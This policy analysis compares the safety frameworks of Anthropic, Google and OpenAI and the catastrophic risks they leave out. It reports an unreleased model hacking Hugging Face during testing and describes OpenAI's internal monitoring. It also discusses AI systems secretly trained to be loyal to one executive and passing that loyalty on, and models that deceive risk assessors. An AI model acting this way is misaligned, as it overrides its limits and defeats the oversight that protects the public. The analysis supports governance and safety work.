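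The correct entry for cyber is therefore "Absent from policy 3.4; grade the compliance framework separately". Reporting that Anthropic has no cyber coverage would be wrong, and an auditor can't call this a coverage gap without grading the compliance framework. The same applies to nuclear weapons, because the Californian definition covers them too. Anthropic's thresholds included nuclear weapons in version 2.2 but no longer do.

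Even if the compliance framework were rated Full, it would still differ from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy in a way worth recording. Anthropic writes the policy around the measures it considers most central and must publish an overall judgement of risk under it. A compliance document follows a legislature's definitions and may change when they do.

### When a model reaches no listed level

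An "Absent" entry matters more for some frameworks than for others, because they differ in how they treat a model that crosses no threshold. Under its framework, Google considers the risk from such a model acceptable and may continue to develop it and release it. Google's reason is that the model shouldn't have the abilities needed to contribute much to a significant or severe harm.

The reasoning is sound only for the risks on Google's list, and only if the tests are good. For example, a model that generals consult during a crisis might consistently overestimate the chance of an enemy attack. If it were no help with weapons or hacking, had no unusual power to manipulate people, and showed no sign of stealth, it would reach none of Google's levels. Its risk would then be acceptable under Google's rule, although nobody had tested it for the bias that made it dangerous.

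Some rule like this is hard to avoid, since a company that had to disprove every conceivable harm would never release anything. Google also has safety practices outside the framework, and it says it continues to look for further areas of severe risk. But Google could narrow the rule by deeming a model acceptable only with respect to the risks it has tested for, which would leave open whether the model's other risks are acceptable.

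OpenAI's wording is closer to that. If a model's scores are low enough, its Safety Advisory Group may conclude that the model lacks High or Critical capability and recommend no further action. This finding covers only the capabilities on OpenAI's list, not risk as a whole, though the practical effect may be the same. Anthropic has no such default in its current policy. Each Risk Report must assess the overall level of risk and explain whether the benefits justify it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, must approve the report. It must also state how Anthropic selected the threats, so outsiders who think one is missing can at least dispute the method.

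### Models that stay inside the company

Developers use their newest models themselves, often long before release, and many safeguards do not apply at that stage. The next table shows which protections Google and OpenAI require for a model that has reached a threshold. "Security" means protecting the model's parameters from theft and tampering.

| Threshold reached | During development | Internal use | External release |
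|---|---|---|---|
| Google: weapons, cyber or manipulation | Security | Security | Security and safeguards against misuse |
| Google: AI research or misalignment | Security | Security, plus safeguards for high-risk uses | Security and safeguards |
| OpenAI High: biological and chemical | Security | Security | Security and safeguards against misuse |
| OpenAI High: cyber | Security | Security, plus safeguards against misalignment for large-scale use | Security and safeguards against misuse |
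| OpenAI High: AI self-improvement | Security | Security | Security |
| OpenAI Critical: any category | Halt until OpenAI has specified safeguards, then apply them | Same safeguards | Same safeguards |

For weapons, the lighter treatment of internal use is reasonable, because a company's staff are few compared with the public and the company has checked their backgrounds. The argument is weaker for cyber, since a model with strong hacking skills can do damage even if no employee is malicious.

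In 2026, for example, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing it. Constantin reports that OpenAI's monitoring was not running on the model. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI said it had focused its monitoring on internal deployments and major runs of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. It had considered these its riskiest work and had not extended the monitoring to every run in which a model used tools.

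The company then made its rules much stricter. Detectors now inspect a model's internal activity at every token (a small unit of text) and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert concerns a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. Monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. OpenAI requires it for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools on models at least as capable as GPT‑5.6 Sol, and since 7 August has required it for every use of Astra with tools.

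These are substantial safeguards for internal use, but OpenAI describes them in a company post, so an auditor who graded only the Preparedness Framework would miss them. They should not get full credit either, because OpenAI can change a practice described in a post without amending its framework. The best course is to list them beside the grade until OpenAI adds them to the framework, as it says it intends to. In September, OpenAI went further and argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, though it described fully rigorous safety cases as an aspiration.

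OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework covers internal use less fully. It applies to released models and, for risks that arise when a model gets around oversight, only "in some cases internally". The two exploratory "Full" ratings for escape and sabotage therefore apply mainly to released models, although either risk could begin in a company's own data centre.

Anthropic relies on disclosure instead. Its Risk Reports must cover any internal model whose misalignment or automated research risks significantly exceed those in earlier reports. This includes, at least, every model Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. Anthropic must also publish an analysis within 30 days of deciding that an internal model poses much greater risks of these kinds than any model it has analysed publicly. No matching rule covers an internal model that is exceptionally good at designing weapons,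 so the public might first hear of such a model when Anthropic releases it.

Google assesses a new frontier model before its first external deployment, but a footnote in its framework allows it to skip the assessment for low-risk deployments, such as giving the model to a few trusted testers. An internal governance body must first judge that the remaining risk would be acceptable even if the model had reached one of the framework's capability levels.

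### Whom the safeguards are meant to stop

A framework can cover a risk but exclude some of the people who might cause it. Google's nuclear grade is qualified because its threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons covers help to "low to medium resourced actors". That description fits terrorist groups, but governments are the most likely to build a nuclear weapon, and most of their weapons programmes would fall outside it. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework had a threshold for helping moderately resourced state programmes. Version 3.4 refers instead to a well-funded team with, for example, millions of dollars and recent doctoral graduates from top programmes.

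Thieves can misuse a model as well as users, because anyone who steals it can remove its safeguards. Google measures its security on a scale from RAND, an American research organisation, on which higher levels protect against stronger attackers. For all its misuse thresholds, it recommends security slightly above level 2, aimed at insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. It accepts that state attackers might want a model with strong cyber abilities, but argues that automated defences would limit the damage from a theft and that tighter security would slow innovation too much. A Full rating for cyber therefore does not include protection from the most capable thieves.

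Version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework aimed its ASL-3 security standard at non-state attackers, and the company still uses ASL-3 protections as its minimum for chemical and biological weapons. For models that could help create new weapons of these kinds, Anthropic recommends that the industry reach roughly RAND security level 4. Its own plan at that threshold is to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses.

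Employees are the other group to look for. Google includes insider threats in its measures against theft, but requires nothing extra to stop staff from misusing a model they are allowed to use. It considers that risk "effectively addressed by our baseline controls", such as background checks and access restrictions. Those controls may well be enough against a disgruntled engineer, but would do much less against senior executives, who can often change them. Anthropic raises that problem directly, but only in its recommendations for the stage at which AI can automate research. Its own plan for that stage includes logging all critical development work and using AI to search the logs for worrying behaviour by people or models.

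### Mistakes that change the grades

The easiest way to get a grade wrong is to use an old version of a framework. On 10 August 2026, Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) listed harmful persuasion among the high-risk areas in OpenAI's framework, almost sixteen months after OpenAI had removed it. An auditor who trusted that description might enter Full where the correct grade is Excluded. Using version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework instead of 3.4 would change at least three of its twelve grades. Nuclear weapons would go from Absent to Full, and cyberattacks from Absent to Tracked only. Manipulation would go from Absent to Excluded, because Anthropic wrote in a footnote to version 2.2 that persuasion was "not yet sufficiently understood" to include. Auditors can avoid these errors by recording the version number and date beside every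 grade and checking the developer's own page again on the day they publish the audit.

A second error is to count headings, which gives every risk category equal weight. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework has four categories, including cyber offence and manipulation. It sets three tiers for cyber offence but none for manipulation, for which OpenAI suggests that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. The heading for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks is also misleading, because the only specific weapons in its tiers are biological or chemical. OpenAI explains why nuclear and radiological threats are hard to study and promises more research.

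Each grade should include the name of the document it comes from and the stage of a model's life it applies to, because a developer's coverage may be split between two documents. Someone who read only the Preparedness Framework would conclude that OpenAI has no threshold for a model that escapes human control, although its other framework has three exploratory tiers for loss of control. Someone who combined the two would find six grades of "Full" and might wrongly assume that all six protect the public from models still in the laboratory.

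## Catastrophic risks that few or no frameworks list

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI set no threshold for a small group seizing power, AI turning a military crisis into a war, an accidental collapse of essential services, or people gradually losing control of their institutions. Of the three, only Google sets a threshold for mass manipulation.

Other developers do not appear to fill these gaps. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce risks from AI, compared eight developers in late 2025. Meta's framework focused on cyberattacks and on chemical and biological weapons, and xAI's on malicious use and loss of control. The institute found no published framework from DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud.

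### Mass manipulation

A model can hold separate conversations with millions of people, learn what each one cares about and adjust its argument as they reply. At the extreme, someone could use this ability to bring down an elected government or build public support for a war. They could also target a handful of officials. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template based mainly on the EU's Code of Practice, counts attempts to sway "high-stakes decision-makers" as harmful manipulation.

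There is more evidence that AI can manipulate people than that such manipulation could cause a catastrophe. According to the 2026 International AI Safety Report, AI-generated content can change people's beliefs in experiments as effectively as content written by people. Real campaigns have used AI for manipulation, but the practice was not yet widespread at the time of the report.

In the trial version of its framework, published in December 2023, OpenAI graded four risks from low to critical, including persuasion. It dropped persuasion in April 2025 and chose to rely on its terms of service and on monitoring instead of tests before release (Fortune, 2025). In the framework it wrote to comply with the law, OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of harm for three risk categories but is still working out how to assess a fourth, manipulation.

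Google's threshold is a model that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings, enough to cause additional expected harm at a severe scale. Google accepts much of what OpenAI says about the risk, namely that the harm would come relatively slowly and that society has ways to defend itself. But Google uses those points to decide how tightly to guard a manipulative model against theft, while OpenAI cites the need for society-wide solutions as part of its case for handling persuasion outside its main framework. Google's approach is better because slow harm can still be very large.

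OpenAI's doubts about testing before release are more persuasive. Suppose a campaign reaches 10% of voters and gets one in twenty of them to switch sides. That is 0.5% of voters, but the gap between the parties moves by one percentage point because each switch takes a vote from one side and gives it to the other. That could decide a close election but not a landslide. The model would have the same test score in both cases, so no score can show how much harm will follow.

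That is a reason to add monitoring, but not to stop testing. Monitoring starts only after release, when a campaign may already be under way, and it misses the same things a usage policy misses. European officials treat testing and monitoring as complementary. In July 2026 they met companies that had signed the Code and discussed how data on real-world use could support risk assessments, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*.

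Manipulation is on the Code's compulsory list. The European Partnership for Democracy's *Democracy and Electoral Processes GPAI comment* (2025) welcomes the category but calls its wording too vague, especially on election integrity and civic participation. A company could comply by studying false political messages without checking, for example, whether its chatbot gives voters the wrong polling date.

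### Seizure of power by a small group

People who want to seize a state have always needed others to help them, or at least not resist. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) gives the example of the Chilean coup of 1973. President Salvador Allende's coalition had raised its share of the vote from 36% to 44% six months earlier, but that support could not stop the armed forces from turning against the government, though the generals still needed soldiers to obey them.

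*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could remove that need. A head of state could insist that military robots and automated officials put the leader's orders above the law. Competition with other countries might push an army to adopt such systems before they were safe.

The loyalty could also be secret. The chief executive of an AI company could tell the AI systems that do its research to make the next generation of models loyal to the chief executive, and no other person would need to know. Those models would pass the loyalty on to their successors. Eventually an army might buy robots run by these successors, which would pass its security tests and later carry out a coup.

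Even without loyal systems in the army, a few executives or officials could keep the best models to themselves and use them to plan strategy, design weapons or hack into robots the military already owned. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a paper on how companies use unreleased models, describes a similar case in which an executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted access to a new system and begin to use it for their own ends.

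Part of the worry is how large an AI workforce could be. Davidson and colleagues cite a forecast that by 2030 the largest AI company could perform about 10²³ calculations per second. Estimates for a human brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If AI used computing power as efficiently as a brain does, the company could run between 1 million (10²³ ÷ 10¹⁷) and 10 billion (10²³ ÷ 10¹³) copies of a human-level worker.

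A small lead could also grow. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) explains that if growth speeds up, the leader pulls further ahead even when everyone follows the same growth path. Suppose output doubles in one year, quadruples in the next and grows sixteenfold in the third. A group one year ahead of its rival will have twice the rival's output, then four times, then sixteen times. If output instead doubled every year, the leading group would always have twice as much.

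The evidence is indirect, because nobody has staged a coup with AI. Researchers have built "sleeper agents", models that hide a goal until they can act on it, so secret loyalty is technically possible, and past coups have succeeded with just a few battalions. The argument also depends on AI systems that surpass the best human experts in the skills needed to take power. Davidson and colleagues wrote in April 2025 that this was far beyond the models of the time. Models have since come much closer in one of those skills, hacking, as OpenAI's Critical rating for Astra shows, but building robots that could replace an army would require a much bigger advance.

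Anthropic comes closest to covering the risk. Its threshold for automated research refers to progress that could bring "rapid disruptions to the global balance of power", although for now Anthropic tests only for the automation of AI research. At that threshold, it recommends that developers show even malicious insiders with the most access would get no significant help in causing a catastrophe. It expects this to require controls on everyone, including the chief executive. It also recommends evidence that nobody has trained dangerous goals into a model, on purpose or by accident. A secret loyalty would probably count as a dangerous goal.

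Anthropic says it cannot commit to these industry-wide recommendations alone, because if a careful company paused, the least careful ones would set the pace of development. This argument is fair for pausing but much weaker for controls on a chief executive. Such controls protect the public from that executive whatever other companies do, and they would burden a company far less than stopping a training run.

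The other two developers offer less. OpenAI writes that its approach to Critical models will need to withstand malicious insiders as well as outsiders, but does not describe how. Google relies on background checks and access restrictions.

None of the three developers explains in its framework why it leaves out the seizure of power. One likely reason is that a coup is not a skill that anyone can test in a model. Another is that the people who run a framework are among those it would have to restrain. Anthropic's chief executive helps draw up changes to its policy, though the board must approve them, and OpenAI's leaders have the final say on releases. These arrangements make an outside check more important, though they are not evidence of bad intent.

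Most of the useful safeguards don't depend on a test score, so developers can adopt them even though testing is difficult. For example, an outsider can check whether a single person is able to use an unrestricted model without leaving a record, or delete the record afterwards. A developer could attach these safeguards to a threshold it already has, such as the one for automated research. Davidson and colleagues also recommend searching models, training data and code for hidden loyalties, and making security strong enough to hold against senior executives.

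They concede that a powerful leader might remove many of these protections on the way to power. But they reply that one person cannot remove all of them, and that some leaders will think of seizing power only if they see an easy opportunity.

A harder problem is that one of their proposals conflicts with safeguards against misuse. They want developers to share their most advanced capabilities with several independent groups so that no small group has exclusive access. OpenAI's limits on who could use Astra's strongest cyber abilities are a sensible protection against criminals, but they also concentrate those abilities. If a framework covers only misuse by outsiders, following it will always mean giving access to fewer people. Giving access to a few institutions that can monitor one another, such as a legislature's technical staff and an independent laboratory, would reduce the danger of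 a coup without releasing the model to the public.

### Gradual loss of human control over institutions

People could also lose power without anyone taking it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) starts from the idea that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Votes and purchases give people direct influence, but their ability to withhold work matters too.

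If AI does work better and more cheaply than people, organisations need people less, and those that keep humans in charge lose ground to those that do not. Losses in one area then weaken people's position in others. A company that earns its money with very few employees can lobby for laws that suit it, and a government that taxes such companies depends less on its citizens' incomes. Similarly, rulers of oil-rich states who live off oil revenue often have less reason to listen to the public. Eventually, people might be unable to regain control or even to secure what they need to live, even if no AI system rebelled or deceived anyone.

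Critics reply that people would still own the machines and could still vote, so they would change course once they saw their influence shrinking. Retired people, for example, do no paid work but keep their property and political rights. Critics also argue that AI systems that truly served their users would warn them and help them to organise. Some therefore think the real danger is AI that does not do what people want, a problem developers already study.

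The example of retired people offers limited reassurance, because they live in states that still depend on millions of workers, many of whom expect to retire themselves. Helpful AI does not remove competitive pressure either. An honest assistant might tell a manager that replacing the staff will save the company, and every rival's assistant might give the same advice. But the critics are right that the outcome requires many people to fail to respond over a long period. Kulveit and colleagues describe a coherent mechanism and support it with historical comparisons, but this path has much less direct evidence than AI-assisted hacking.

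Capability tests on a single model could not detect growing dependence on AI. A benefits agency, for example, might use a model that decides claims correctly 99% of the time. In the first year the model handles one claim in a hundred, and staff check its work. Ten years later it handles all of them, and nobody left at the agency knows how to decide a claim. The model's score is still 99%, but the agency now depends on it, and a test before release cannot measure that dependence.

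Someone could measure it in the agency by finding out how long the agency could operate with the model switched off or how often an official overturns a decision. Useful signs across a country would include the share of tax revenue that comes from wages. Developers could help by publishing how much their customers delegate to their models, though this would give only a partial measure. It is therefore reasonable for frameworks to set no capability threshold for this risk, but harder to justify omitting it altogether, since developers sell the replacement for human work and could at least commit to reporting on its spread.

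### Essential services, armed forces and state surveillance

In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals and banks. No AI model was responsible, but if thousands of hospitals, power companies and banks relied on one model, a single mistake in an update could affect them all on the same day.

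Existing thresholds mostly don't cover accidents of this kind. Anthropic expects its threshold for misaligned systems to apply one day to AI used in governments and other high-stakes settings, but that threshold concerns sabotage, so it wouldn't cover a model that cuts off a city's power by mistake. California's law almost certainly excludes such accidents too, because they fit none of the three kinds of conduct it covers.

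Developers can reasonably answer that the hospital or power company decides how to use a model and that specialist regulators oversee both. That answer works for a single hospital, whose managers can test the software and keep a backup. It works less well when every hospital uses the same supplier, because each hospital's managers see only their own share of the risk, and only the developer knows how many customers it has. A developer could commit to releasing updates in stages once its model supports a certain number of essential services, which would be easy to measure.

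The danger in military use is that a commander might trust an AI system when it is wrong. In 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a false alarm. An officer with only minutes to decide might find it much harder to make that judgement if the warning came from an AI system whose advice had been right many times before.

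Developers could test for part of this danger. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had five language models play the governments of imaginary countries. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases a model used nuclear weapons. The experiment gave different models the same crisis and compared what they did, which is how developers already test for many other risks. However, those models are long out of date, and a simulated war is a poor guide to a real one.

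Mass surveillance belongs with the seizure of power on the checklist of twelve risks, because a government that can find every opponent early may be impossible to remove. It has no separate entry because watching people does not by itself kill thousands. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) warned that automated analysis of images and sound would let states process information on a massive scale and suppress debate. In one of its fictional scenes, a man called Avinash writes angry posts about his government and buys materials for a protest. An official then comes for him and says that 99.9% accuracy is beyond dispute.

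The figure is easy to dispute. If it means that the system is wrong about one person in a thousand, then in a country of 50 million people with 500 violent plotters, the system would flag nearly all the plotters along with about 50,000 innocent people. About 99 of every 100 people it flagged would be innocent. Those errors may not matter much to a government that wants to frighten its critics.

Police in democracies already have far-reaching surveillance tools. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), a paper on how AI systems enable authoritarian rule, cites a 2025 report by the news site 404 Media about a Texas police officer who searched licence plate cameras nationwide for a woman who had had an abortion. The case is far from a catastrophe, but it shows that a camera network can be used for purposes that many of the people it records would never have agreed to.

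### Whether the risks are too hard to measure

The best argument for leaving these risks out of frameworks is that a threshold is useless if nobody can tell when a model has reached it. Google's threshold for manipulation has this weakness. It gives no figure for how much a model must change people's beliefs, so Google could keep releasing models without ever having to conclude that one had reached the threshold. Readers might still think that Google had dealt with the risk.

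In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer argue that poor understanding of a risk does not justify leaving it out. They wrote for a series published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation, but speak only for themselves. Their main example is the March 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, in which Anthropic left out persuasion as too poorly understood. Anthropic also undertook in that policy to make a compelling case that it was not overlooking any threat that posed a substantial risk. Collman and colleagues point out that nobody can make that case about a danger they admit they do not understand. A company could justify leaving persuasion out by showing that the chance of catastrophe was below some stated figure.

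One proposal is for developers to estimate the total risk, including risks nobody has thought of, and to stop when it exceeds the benefits. The total matters because small risks add up. Suppose a company leaves out five independent risks because each has only a 0.2% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.998⁵, or about 1% a year, which few people would accept from a power station.

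One objection is that such numbers would be guesses. One honest team might put the risk from manipulation at 0.01% and another at 5%, and a company with a product to sell would be tempted to publish the lower figure. Collman and colleagues reply that a guess can be criticised and improved, while leaving a risk out in effect treats it as small enough to ignore. They are right that poor understanding of a risk is not evidence of safety. But a guess would be a bad trigger for stopping a training run, and its main use would be to show outsiders what the company believes.

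The International AI Safety Report describes the wider problem as an "evidence dilemma". Governments and companies that act early may adopt measures that do not work, but waiting for better evidence may leave society unprotected. The report also describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that pre-release tests do not reliably predict how a model will behave in the real world. This gap affects even the risks that developers already list, so measurable and unmeasurable risks differ less than the frameworks suggest.

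OpenAI's Research Categories are a workable compromise. For the risks in them, such as nuclear weapons, OpenAI commits to developing the threat models, improving the tests and sharing summaries of its findings where it can. OpenAI could add manipulation, military escalation and the seizure of power to these categories now.

A company also needs a way to notice risks it has not listed. The Future of Life Institute reports that Meta's framework provides for workshops where experts look for new catastrophic outcomes, but it found no comparable process for unknown risks in xAI's framework. Collman and colleagues recommend following the oil industry, where investigators of accidents and near misses check whether the company had already formally recorded the danger. If it had not, they add it to the record, and managers must then either plan for it or formally accept it.

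### Whether governments should handle them instead

Governments have advantages over developers in managing these risks. They command armies, license power companies, hold classified information and can pass laws that bind every developer. There is also a democratic argument for relying on governments, because a company that decided how an elected government could use its armed forces would have a great deal of unaccountable power, which is one of the dangers that critics of narrow frameworks want to prevent.

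But some of these risks come from governments. Davidson and colleagues consider heads of state, military officials and leaders of AI projects the people most likely to stage a coup with AI. A president who wants loyal robots or a list of dissidents will not write a rule against making either. Courts and legislatures might write one, but they would need technical staff to check whether the executive obeyed it.

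Governments also depend on developers for information. Before release, a developer may be the only organisation that knows what a model can do. It also holds the training data and code that would show whether someone had planted a secret loyalty in the model. Davidson and colleagues therefore recommend that developers write rules against helping with coups into their models' instructions and their government contracts, and that governments make such rules compulsory and buy military AI from more than one supplier.

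The defence would be stronger if governments were already doing the job. Even the EU's Code, which goes further than most rules, leaves companies a lot of discretion over which additional risks to assess. METR's template shows how easily a risk can drop out. The August 2025 version gave critical infrastructure and concentration of power as examples of risks for companies to review. The November version asked companies to review harms to public safety, fundamental rights and society as a whole, and no longer mentioned concentration of power.

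## Checking for harm that builds across several risk categories

A developer could set a threshold for every risk on the checklist and still miss a catastrophe, because individually tolerable risks can combine into a disaster. They can combine in three ways. An attacker can use several of a model's abilities in one attack. One risk can make others more likely, as when automated research speeds up the development of every other dangerous ability. And many smaller harms can weaken a society until it cannot recover from a shock it would once have survived.

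### Several abilities in one attack

Suppose an attack has five steps and fails unless all five succeed. Without AI, an attacker has a 0.2 chance of success at each step, and a new model raises this to 0.3. These numbers are invented and don't describe any real weapon.

The developer tests each step separately and strengthens its safeguards if a model at least doubles the chance of success at any step. The new model raises the chance at each step from 0.2 to 0.3, a factor of only 1.5, so it passes every test. But the chance that the whole attack succeeds rises about 7.6-fold, from 0.2⁵ = 0.00032 (one in 3,125) to 0.3⁵ = 0.00243 (about one in 412). If 1,000 groups tried the attack each year, the expected number of successes would rise from about one every three years to more than two a year.

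Lowering the trigger would not help much. To catch a doubling of the overall chance of success, the developer would have to react whenever a model raised the chance at each of the five steps by 15%, because 1.15⁵ is about 2. Reliably detecting a rise from 0.2 to 0.23 at one step would take a trial with nearly 3,000 people using the model and as many working without it, so the developer has to assess the whole attack instead.

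The calculation assumes that the steps are independent, so that a team that succeeds at one is no more likely to succeed at the next. In practice, a skilled team tends to do well at all of them. At the extreme, the same 20% of teams would succeed at all five steps and the rest would fail at all of them. The overall chance of success would then be 0.2, and a model that raised it to 0.3 would multiply it by only 1.5. The model's effect would no longer compound across steps, but the attack would be far more likely to succeed than the first calculation suggested.

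Safeguards can also fail together. If an attack has five steps and a filter stops nine in ten harmful requests at each step, with independent failures, an attacker gets past the filter at all five steps only once in 100,000 attempts. If one jailbreak works at every step, the attacker's success rate could be one in ten.

Attacks can also do more damage together than they would separately. Suppose a nerve agent released in a city would kill 600 people, and a cyberattack on the city's emergency phone lines would kill 30. If both happened on the same night, ambulances would arrive late and 2,000 people might die. Only the combination reaches the "thousands" in OpenAI's definition of severe harm. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues more generally that interactions can change the size of each loss, so adding up estimates from isolated scenarios can give the wrong total.

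Existing thresholds catch some combinations of abilities. Google defines each of its critical levels as the minimal set of abilities a model would need to cause severe harm along a foreseeable path. Meta starts from catastrophic outcomes and maps how they could happen, according to a passage quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). Both methods can cover a long chain of steps within one category, such as biological weapons, but they are more likely to miss a path that runs through two categories, each with its own test. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) notes that thresholds do not usually combine one ability at a certain level with another at a different level. OpenAI's concern about cyber skills combined with long-term autonomy is an exception.

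### One risk that raises the others

Automated AI research is the clearest example of harm that builds across several risk categories. Anthropic warns that it could speed up progress so much that all the other threats in its policy "(and more) develop very quickly".

Suppose a developer expects its models to reach a dangerous level of biological skill in 18 months and needs 12 months to prepare the safeguards, which leaves six months to spare. If automated research doubles the pace of progress, the dangerous model arrives after nine months, three months before the safeguards are ready. A biological test of today's model would give the same result in both cases. AI could also speed up work on the safeguards, so the developer needs to know whether that work is accelerating as much as the models' biological skill.

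Automated research would also make sabotage harder to detect. Anthropic expects that by then AI systems might do much of the analysis behind its risk assessments and might be good at deception. If so, much of the key evidence would be suspect.

According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low" in its August 2026 report, citing recent cybersecurity incidents. The same report described signs that its models were getting better at automating research. Each change may be modest, but faster research leaves less time to correct misalignment, so developers need to assess the two together.

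### Smaller harms that weaken recovery

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguishes two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a decline from which humanity could never recover. A *decisive* catastrophe is an abrupt, large-scale event, usually caused by a superintelligent system. In a well-known thought experiment, for example, a system told to make paperclips takes over the world's resources to make more of them. In an *accumulative* catastrophe, a series of smaller disruptions gradually weakens society until a trigger causes an irreversible collapse.

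A decisive catastrophe starts with a single system that can reach almost everything at once. In an accumulative catastrophe, many less powerful systems each disturb only part of society, such as financial markets or public debate, and these disturbances then make one another worse.

Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative version with a scenario set in 2040. AI-generated falsehoods have made rational public debate nearly impossible, automation has eliminated almost 40% of pre-2025 jobs, and mass surveillance has damaged trust in governments. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts power on three continents. Already unstable markets crash, and riots break out. Governments are too busy with crises at home to respond together, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

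The cyberattack is the most visible cause, but the earlier damage determines whether society recovers. Suppose a country can repair 100 damaged substations a month and has enough emergency supplies for four months. If an attack disables 300 substations, the repairs take three months and the supplies last. If years of economic trouble have already halved the number of repair crews, the repairs take six months and the supplies run out two months before they are finished.

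Kasirzadeh answers two objections. The first is that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that today's world is much more interconnected, as the rapid spread of COVID-19 and its economic effects showed. This is good evidence that shocks spread, but not that recovery becomes impossible, since the same connections also carry vaccines and aid. The second objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh replies that this complexity reflects the real world and should lead to better monitoring, but doesn't say which warning signs would show that a society was close to collapse.

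The existential version therefore remains a hypothesis, supported by a scenario and by comparisons with systems such as power grids and the climate. In a weaker version, accumulated damage causes an otherwise survivable shock to kill thousands of people. This requires much less to go wrong and is reason enough to check whether the frameworks cover the risk. It differs from the gradual loss of human influence, which could happen without any collapse.

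Safety frameworks are poorly suited to finding harm that builds across risk categories. Each contributing harm may be too small to count as catastrophic, and a law limited to single incidents would cover only the final one. Kasirzadeh also describes a "risk fragmentation problem", in which specialists in social harms and specialists in catastrophes work separately and nobody tracks how social harms lead to catastrophes.

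### What the frameworks require

A test for compound risk would specify a combination of risks and a way to measure it, and some results would change what the developer does. Google, Anthropic and the EU have provisions that relate to compound risk, but none of them is a test of this kind.

Google calls research ability a "cross-cutting risk factor" and sets thresholds for it, which responds to one form of compound risk. Otherwise it assesses models against one level at a time. Its framework describes protections that make the risk acceptable "relative just to the specific" level a model has reached, although Google says other considerations may lead it to do more. A model just short of three levels might set off an early alert for each, but the framework does not require anyone to test the three abilities together.

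Anthropic's policy requires each Risk Report to make an overall judgement but gives no method for combining the separate threats into one. The February 2026 report has a chapter for each threat, and the "overall assessment of risk" in the chapter on automated research covers only that threat. The August report is also divided by threat, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz describes in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

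The policy allows Anthropic to send different sections to different experts, so outside review can follow the same divisions. METR (2026) reviewed the February chapter on automated research and concluded that the report did not adequately support its claim that the risk was very low. An overall judgement based on such chapters would have the same weaknesses.

The EU's Code of Practice comes closest to a test for harm that builds across risk categories. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* lists "compounding or cascading" among the characteristics that companies consider when they identify systemic risks, meaning that a risk can trigger other systemic risks or chain reactions. Companies otherwise analyse each risk separately, but they must also explain to the EU's AI Office how they judge whether the "overall systemic risk" is acceptable, and they may not proceed with a model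 whose risks are unacceptable. The Code does not say how to make this judgement, so a company could still approve each risk in turn and then declare the total acceptable.

Harm across several categories is hard to assess partly because developers have no common scale. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy et al., 2025) recommends that companies link every threshold to the likelihood and severity of harm, and explain how they combine results from different methods. Without that link, nobody can say how much a High rating for cyber adds to the risk from "significant" help with a biological weapon.

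### Methods from nuclear power and finance

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of diagram that nuclear engineers use to study how failures combine. A *fault tree* starts with a disaster and works back to the failures that could cause it. An *event tree* starts with one failure, such as a power cut, and follows what could happen next.

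Suppose a reactor loses its cooling only if two backup generators both fail, and each fails one time in 100. If the failures are independent, both fail one time in 10,000. If there is also a one in 1,000 chance of a flood that disables both generators, the total risk rises to about one in 900, and this shared cause accounts for most of it. In 2011, a tsunami flooded nearly all the backup generators at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan.

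AI researchers have begun to adapt these methods. They choose a representative attack, divide it into steps and estimate how likely each step is to succeed without AI. They then use test results to estimate how much an AI model helps, and combine the estimates. Ziosi and colleagues report that researchers have applied this approach to nine models of cyber risk. It could also cover an attack that involved chemistry or manipulation as well, if specialists from each area worked on one tree.

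The probabilities in a fault tree for AI would be much less reliable than those for a reactor. Engineers can count how often generators fail to start, but nobody has a comparable record of AI catastrophes. Attackers also adapt, so blocking one route may lead them to try another that is not on the tree. British nuclear regulators consider a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant per year unacceptable, so they can compare an estimate with that limit, but AI developers have no agreed limit. For now, fault trees are more useful for finding shared causes and critical steps than for calculating the chance of disaster.

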